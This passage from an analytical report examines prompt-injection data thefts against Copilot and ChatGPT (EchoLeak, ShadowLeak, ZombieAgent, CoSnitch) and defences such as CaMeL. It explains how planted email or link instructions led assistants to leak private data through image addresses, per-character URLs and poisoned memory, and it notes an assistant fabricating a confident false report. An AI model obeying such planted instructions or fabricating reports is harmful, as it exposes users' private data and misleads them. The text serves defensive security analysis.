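Even the technical evidence may disappear. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. If a theft went unnoticed for more than 30 days, the investigator might have no record that the email entered the model's input.

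*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 incidents in a single personal assistant, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its results to its owner through messaging apps. The incidents all occurred between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Each went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automatic check appeared normal.

The incidents Wu classified were malfunctions, and none of the five classes is for attacks. They are quirks of the operating environment, wrong design assumptions, lost error messages, fabrication by the model, and skipped operating steps. In one case, a bug saved an error page in place of the news the model was meant to receive. The model then wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest.

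Wu found four fabrications of this kind and argues that the model behaved as trained in all of them. Wu attributes the failure to the surrounding software, which gave the model polluted material. The same reasoning applies to EchoLeak, where Copilot's software put a stranger's instructions into the model's input. It leads to a conclusion similar to that of David C, who argues that a language model is inherently confusable.

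Wu divides the cause of each incident into three layers. The trigger is the external event that started it, the amplifier is the architectural flaw that spread it, and the concealer is whatever was missing that would have let people notice it. The analyst must also explain why the incident didn't happen earlier, by finding the conditions that coincided for the first time. Many of these conditions are harmless on their own and had been present for a long time. This resembles Reason's account of latent conditions combining with a local trigger.

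In EchoLeak, the email was the trigger, and mixing outside mail with private data was an amplifier. The concealer is the most useful addition because it covers the email's missing citation, which failed Reason's test of necessity. Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the problem went unnoticed and who noticed it, both of which an investigator of a real theft would want to know.

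An attacker can also cause some of the concealment. Wu's concealers were absences, such as a missing alert, but the EchoLeak email contained an instruction to hide the email, so the trigger and part of the concealment came from the same person. People discovered about 70% of Wu's silent failures by looking at the assistant's output, and an attacker who can tell the model what to show the user can make such discoveries less likely.

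Wu's figures call for some caution. Wu and an AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Nearly every incident had all three layers, but Wu had selected incidents with a silent phase, so it is unsurprising that each had a concealer. In a review of 15 incidents, the automated governance checks had prevented none in advance but could block 87% from recurring. Selection affects this result too, because any failure the checks had prevented would never have entered the collection. Wu was also the system's only human operator, so the study could reveal little about managers.

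The table shows where each method would put three elements of EchoLeak.

| Method | The attacker | The model's compliance | The management decision | What the method tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason's active failures and latent conditions | The source of a local trigger, unless sabotage includes outsiders | A latent tendency, and an event on the day that may be a technical fault | A latent condition | Attackers who learn from failed attempts; factors that only hide a theft |
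| Attack, vulnerability and intrusion | An intruder who introduces a malicious external fault | A failure of the model and a fault in the product | A deliberate or accidental development fault, or incompetence | Deadlines, priorities and unanswered warnings |
| STAMP and STPA-Sec | Part of the worst-case environment, considered in detail at the last step | An unsafe control action | A control action at a higher level | Routes missing from the diagram; how likely an attack is to succeed |
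| System, contextual and cognitive factors | The source of a contextual factor | A cognitive error | No category, though its results may be system or contextual factors | Who made a decision, and why |
| Trigger, amplifier and concealer | The source of the trigger and part of the concealment | Behaviour as trained, given polluted input | No category, though its results may be amplifiers or concealers | Intent; pressures inside a company |

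## What each causal description leads people to fix

Whichever method an investigator uses, the vendor will use her findings to decide what to repair. If she names the attacker's email as the cause of a leak, the vendor's engineers will probably try to recognise similar emails. If she names the model's compliance, they will retrain the model. If she names the decision to combine outside mail with private files, they will have to change the product, which takes longer and may annoy customers. Reason used a distinction between types and tokens of failure to argue that repairs aimed at one particular act seldom achieve much.

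### Types, tokens and tokenism

Deficient training is a type of failure whose tokens, or particular instances, may include undue time pressure in one part of a plant and ignorance of the system in another. A company could deal with each token as it came to light, but Reason pointed out that correcting the training could in principle get rid of a large class of them. Time pressure is also a type, whose tokens are the hurried acts it leads people to commit.

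Reason called repairs "tokenism" when they concentrate on preventing specific unsafe acts from recurring. He considered this futile because a single precondition, such as time pressure, can lead to an almost unlimited variety of unsafe acts. Chance helps to decide which ones occur, and nobody can foresee most of them. He accepted that targeted programmes can reduce some recognisable unsafe acts, such as working without safety equipment. He also accepted that others will occur whatever a company does, so it needs defences to keep those acts from causing harm.

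The case against tokenism is stronger for prompt injection, because attackers deliberately vary their emails. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), a security company's account of a flaw in ChatGPT, points out that filters also have few fixed patterns to look for, because planted instructions don't have to follow the strict grammar of a programming language.

Deciding which repairs count as tokenism is harder, because a type can itself be a token of a broader type. In EchoLeak, the Teams service was one token of a type, permitted sites that will fetch an outside address on request. That type was a token of a broader one, in which the browser loads addresses that the model has composed. Microsoft could have removed the Teams service from the list of permitted sites, checked every site on the list, or stopped the browser from loading such addresses at all. An investigator can compare these repairs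 by asking how much an attacker would have to change to get the same data out.

### Three targets for a repair

The table applies that question to the main kinds of remedy, with EchoLeak as the example.

| Target of the repair | Example for EchoLeak | What the attacker would have to change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known input | Train the classifier on emails like the one Aim sent | The wording | Harmless text that the filter blocks |
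| One route out | Take the Teams service off the list of permitted sites | The route | Whatever feature used the route |
| A condition in the design | Keep outside mail out of any input that holds private files | The whole method, if another exists | Tasks the assistant can no longer do |

Trying to recognise malicious inputs can make an assistant much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues also attacked, in front of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Without a detector, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, a loss of about two-fifths. Attacks adapted to PIGuard still succeeded 8.2% of the time, so a persistent attacker could get past it. These results come from one detector and one model, and other filters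 may block harmless text less often.

Designers can remove a latent condition in several ways. They can separate privileges, and Radware recommends using different permissions and service accounts for reading and acting. They can also limit which abilities an assistant combines. For example, once it has read a stranger's text, it can't use private data or contact outside servers until it starts afresh. Vendors can also offer restricted modes. Radware suggests starting with an assistant that can only read and analyse, then allowing supervised actions after a security review.

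These measures all make the assistant less capable. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept this. Their designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks in order to make it more secure.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") is a design Google DeepMind published in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. He acknowledged that he liked it partly because it builds on his own work.

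In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model can use tools but sees only the user's request, while a quarantined model reads emails and documents but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can tell the software to display a summary without reading it.

DeepMind's researchers found a gap in this proposal. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out exactly the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

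CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program in a restricted version of the language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it in a fixed format, such as an email address.
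3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name. A value derived from an untrusted email counts as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. A policy for sending mail might allow only trusted recipients, in which case the interpreter would refuse to use the address from the notes or ask the user to approve it.

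*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information fix a plan, and the assistant can call only the tools in that plan, in the order it allows. Outside text may determine which of the plan's branches the assistant follows, but it cannot add a new step. The guarantee holds even if the quarantined model obeys every instruction it reads. Protection for the data itself, such as Bob's document, depends on somebody writing the policies correctly.

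This guarantee alone would not have stopped EchoLeak. A CaMeL plan for the employee's question might have been to search the files, have the quarantined model answer from the results, and display the answer. Aim's email could have left that plan unchanged and still got an image address into the answer, and the browser would have sent the data out when it loaded the image. CaMeL would have prevented the theft if a policy had treated displaying such an answer as sending data out, but somebody would have had to think of that route beforehand.

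In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security firm, Tallam and Miller (2025) raise the related objection that CaMeL doesn't inspect the assistant's final answer, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction to a person who then follows it. They also describe side channels, which leak information without breaking a policy. For example, if the number of times a plan fetches a web page equals a secret value, whoever runs the page can learn that value by counting requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a finding by Garby and colleagues that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies, so a value can be labelled as trusted even though untrusted data helped determine it.

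### What CaMeL costs, and its successors

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 tasks from a benchmark of professional work and found that it reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If another file turns out to be needed halfway through a task, an ordinary assistant can open it, whereas CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for it.

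Other measurements vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks on the benchmark AgentDojo but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on the same benchmark, although their reference points to a different paper. Some of the difference probably comes from the models and the set-up. Peters-Gill and colleagues got reasonable results only after they added a description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model has to write its plan without seeing any tool output. A vendor would therefore have to measure the drop in task completion on its own product.

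*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), one of several extensions of CaMeL that year, adapted it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one, which CaMeL does not allow the planning model to do. The planner instead prepared for many possible screens in advance, so the average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

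Agents that follow a fixed plan remained open to what Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". Many plans include a branch for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it without leaving its plan. Policies help little because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to check. The researchers expect any defence against such manipulation to be probabilistic.

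*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before the assistant runs any of it. In one example, a rule forbids disconnecting a company computer from the network without approval. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long analysis. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a model of all the paths it could take, looks for one that breaks the rule, and gives any such path to the planner, which can then correct the plan. It simplifies loops to make this check possible, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

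Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which several assistants pass work to each other. In their demonstration, a coordinator asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected all three agents. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator's plan pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

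Multi-CaMeL, the successor to CaMeL, sends outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. Across 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate in the professional benchmark by a further 3.2 points on average. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the 0.0% rate is weak evidence that multi-CaMeL would stop a persistent attacker.

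In Reason's terms, CaMeL removed a type of failure, the mixing of instructions and data in one stream, but only within a single assistant. The same type of failure recurred where two assistants interacted. An investigator who credits a vendor with removing a condition therefore needs to specify which part of the system the vendor removed it from.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

If Reason was right about tokenism, a narrow repair should still allow another flaw that depends on the same condition. Two flaws in ChatGPT provide a fairly direct test, because Radware has described the repair made between them.

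ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT when a user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden in its formatting. When the user asked for a summary of the inbox, ChatGPT read the instructions, added private details to the attacker's web address and opened it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it left no record on the network of the user's employer. In Radware's tests, a simple version worked about half the time, and a more carefully written one worked considerably more often.

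OpenAI confirmed the flaw and fixed it. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. This closed one route, but ChatGPT could still read a stranger's email alongside private mail and open an address that the stranger supplied.

Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent on 8 January. As The Hacker News explains, the attacker now supplied a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit, and had ChatGPT open them in the order that spelled out the private data. ChatGPT didn't change any of the addresses, so it followed the new rule while sending the data out one character at a time.

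The second flaw thus involved the same condition as the first. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, the researchers also got ChatGPT to save malicious rules in its long-term memory, so that the theft could continue in later conversations without another email. The ban on altering addresses was never meant to cover this addition.

OpenAI's next repair seems to have been broader. *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, reports that ChatGPT may no longer open links from emails unless the links appear in a public index. The summary is a fairly weak source, but if it is correct, OpenAI moved from a rule about altered addresses to a rule about where addresses come from. The new rule would be harder for an attacker to get around, but the stranger's email still reaches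 the model together with the user's private mail.

### Reprompt and CoSnitch in Copilot

The evidence from Microsoft's consumer Copilot supports a different conclusion. Microsoft learned of Reprompt, an attack in which a link to Microsoft's own site ran a stranger's prompt, in August 2025, and The Next Web reports that the company patched it in January 2026. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack that begins with a prompt inside such a link.

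By the time of CoSnitch, a prompt in a link normally stayed in Copilot's text box until the user submitted it. The researchers asked Copilot why such a prompt could not run automatically, and Copilot's explanation included an undocumented setting. When they added this setting to the link, the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. It could search the user's connected mail, files and calendar. To get the data out, the researchers used Copilot's feature for fetching and summarising web pages to request an address that contained the data.

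Both flaws depended on the same two conditions. A link could submit a stranger's words as the user's prompt, and Copilot could send private data to an outside server. Even CaMeL in its original form would have accepted the planted prompt, because it treats the user's prompt as trusted. A policy on outgoing data might still have stopped the theft.

However, Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, about a month before Microsoft repaired Reprompt, so CoSnitch was not a way around that repair. The public accounts don't describe what the January patch for Reprompt changed, so outsiders can't tell whether it was narrow. The accounts do suggest that the patch left CoSnitch open, even though Microsoft already had the report. Microsoft shipped the CoSnitch patches seven months later, on 18 August 2026, which is better evidence of slow repair than of tokenism.

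Just as little is known about the August fix. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft applied it on its own servers. The journalist guesses that Copilot now refuses to explain its safeguards, but there is no evidence for this. A fix that only added such refusals would make the next flaw harder to find but leave the link and the outgoing request unchanged.

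Varonis also found a flaw called SearchLeak in the business version of Copilot, and exploiting it again required one click on a genuine-looking link. Similar flaws in two products suggest that investigators should look for a shared design decision as well as separate mistakes by the two teams.

### What is known of the EchoLeak repair

Microsoft did not explain in its advisory how it fixed EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral relay a report that the patches added options to restrict Copilot's outside communications. If that is right, at least part of the fix addressed how data could leave Copilot, and some of it depended on customers choosing the stricter setting.

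Outsiders with access to Copilot could check whether the Teams service is still on the list of permitted sites, because a browser has to receive that list before it can enforce it. They could also send themselves emails like Aim's and see whether Copilot follows the instructions, although a refusal might mean only that the classifier now recognises that wording. They could not easily tell whether Microsoft had separated outside mail from private files, which is the change that would matter most.

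About a year after EchoLeak, Varonis got data out of a business version of Copilot with SearchLeak, which is a reason to doubt that Microsoft removed every path for data to leave. But SearchLeak began with a link instead of an email, so it does not show that a stranger's email can still do what Aim's did.

### Why the published flaws are a selected sample

These cases show that a narrow repair can leave a condition in place. They can't show how often that happens, because such cases attract attention only when someone finds a second flaw, and no one announces that a repair has held. Researchers also tend to return to products they know, and the same company found both flaws in each case. Radware and Varonis sell security products and gain publicity from a flaw with a memorable name.

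The bias could also hide failures. Vendors may find and fix repeat flaws without announcing them, and thieves have no reason to publish the ones they find. Few products use designs like CaMeL, so the lack of well-known failures in such products may only mean that few people have attacked them.

A fairer test would take every flaw that vendors fixed in a given year, classify each repair by its target, and count how many products had a related flaw within the next twelve months. It could include the recent flaws that The Hacker News listed when it covered Reprompt, in products including Notion AI, Slack AI, IBM Bob and Claude for Excel. Vendors would have to disclose what they changed, which Microsoft did not do for EchoLeak or CoSnitch.

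James Reason observed that most organisations collect accident reports but rarely have a regular way to learn about latent failures. AI vendors may have a similar gap. A vendor that relies on outside researchers hears about one working attack at a time, and its natural response is to fix what the report describes.

### The case for dealing with the input first

During a data theft, the description that centres on the attacker's message is the most useful, because the victim's staff need to find other copies of the message, cut off the server receiving the data and replace any exposed passwords. They can do this without knowing why the vendor combined outside mail with private files. When somebody published an altered version of Cline, its developers first had to replace that version and revoke the stolen token. Redesigning the bot would not have helped people who had already installed the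 altered version.

Other companies also benefit if the victim's security team shares indicators, which are traces of an attack such as a sender's address or a server's name. The wording of a prompt injection is a poor indicator because an attacker can change it in seconds. The name of the server that receives the stolen data is a better one because the attacker has to set up another server to replace it. But in an attack like ShadowLeak, the request that sends the data out comes from the vendor's servers, so the victim can't supply that indicator unless the vendor keeps records and shares them.

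Measures against the attacker can also protect products that nobody has repaired. If a hosting company takes down his server, every theft that depends on it stops, whichever assistant he was exploiting. If the police arrest him, he can't switch to another vendor's assistant, as he could if Microsoft only fixed Copilot. These measures require an attacker who can be identified and reached. They would have done nothing about the flaws that Aim, Radware and Varonis found, because no thief was involved. Prosecution is also unlikely to stop a group that works for a foreign government.

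The record is mixed on whether narrow repairs are faster than broader ones. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, five to fix Reprompt and eight to fix CoSnitch, with no public sign that it redesigned the product in any of these cases. Cline removed its bot within 30 minutes of Khan's disclosure, which eliminated the dangerous combination. It could act that fast because the project could manage without the bot. Microsoft can't withdraw Copilot's access to email as easily because customers pay for it.

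That loss of usefulness is the strongest objection to repairing conditions. Many companies would reasonably refuse to give up 13 tasks in every 100 to prevent a theft that has never happened to them. Strict designs can also become less secure if they require too many approvals. CaMeL's researchers warn of user fatigue, in which people who have to confirm every email and payment start agreeing to everything. Tallam and Miller suggest reserving the full checks for actions that can't be undone or that outsiders can see, and letting the assistant read an ordinary calendar after a basic check. This would recover some of the lost usefulness, but even reading a calendar carries risk, since the attack on Gemini began that way.

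Filters cause similar losses, however. PIGuard's loss of 35 points was larger than the average loss from CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' test. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't establish that CaMeL causes smaller losses, but a vendor can't assume that its customers will hardly notice the narrow repair.

Reason's two allowances permit both kinds of repair. A vendor can block the known message and close the known route on the first day, then assign someone to fix the latent condition by a set date. The risk is that the vendor closes the case after the first day's work. An investigator can make that harder by stating, next to each repair, what an attacker could still do.

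It is uncertain how long that work will remain unfinished, because the researchers who build these defences don't claim to have a complete one. DeepMind's CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not yet solved, partly because users have to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that no frontier model withstood every attack in the public competition that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to report. A vendor that waits for a model that never follows a stranger's instructions may leave its customers' files exposed for years.
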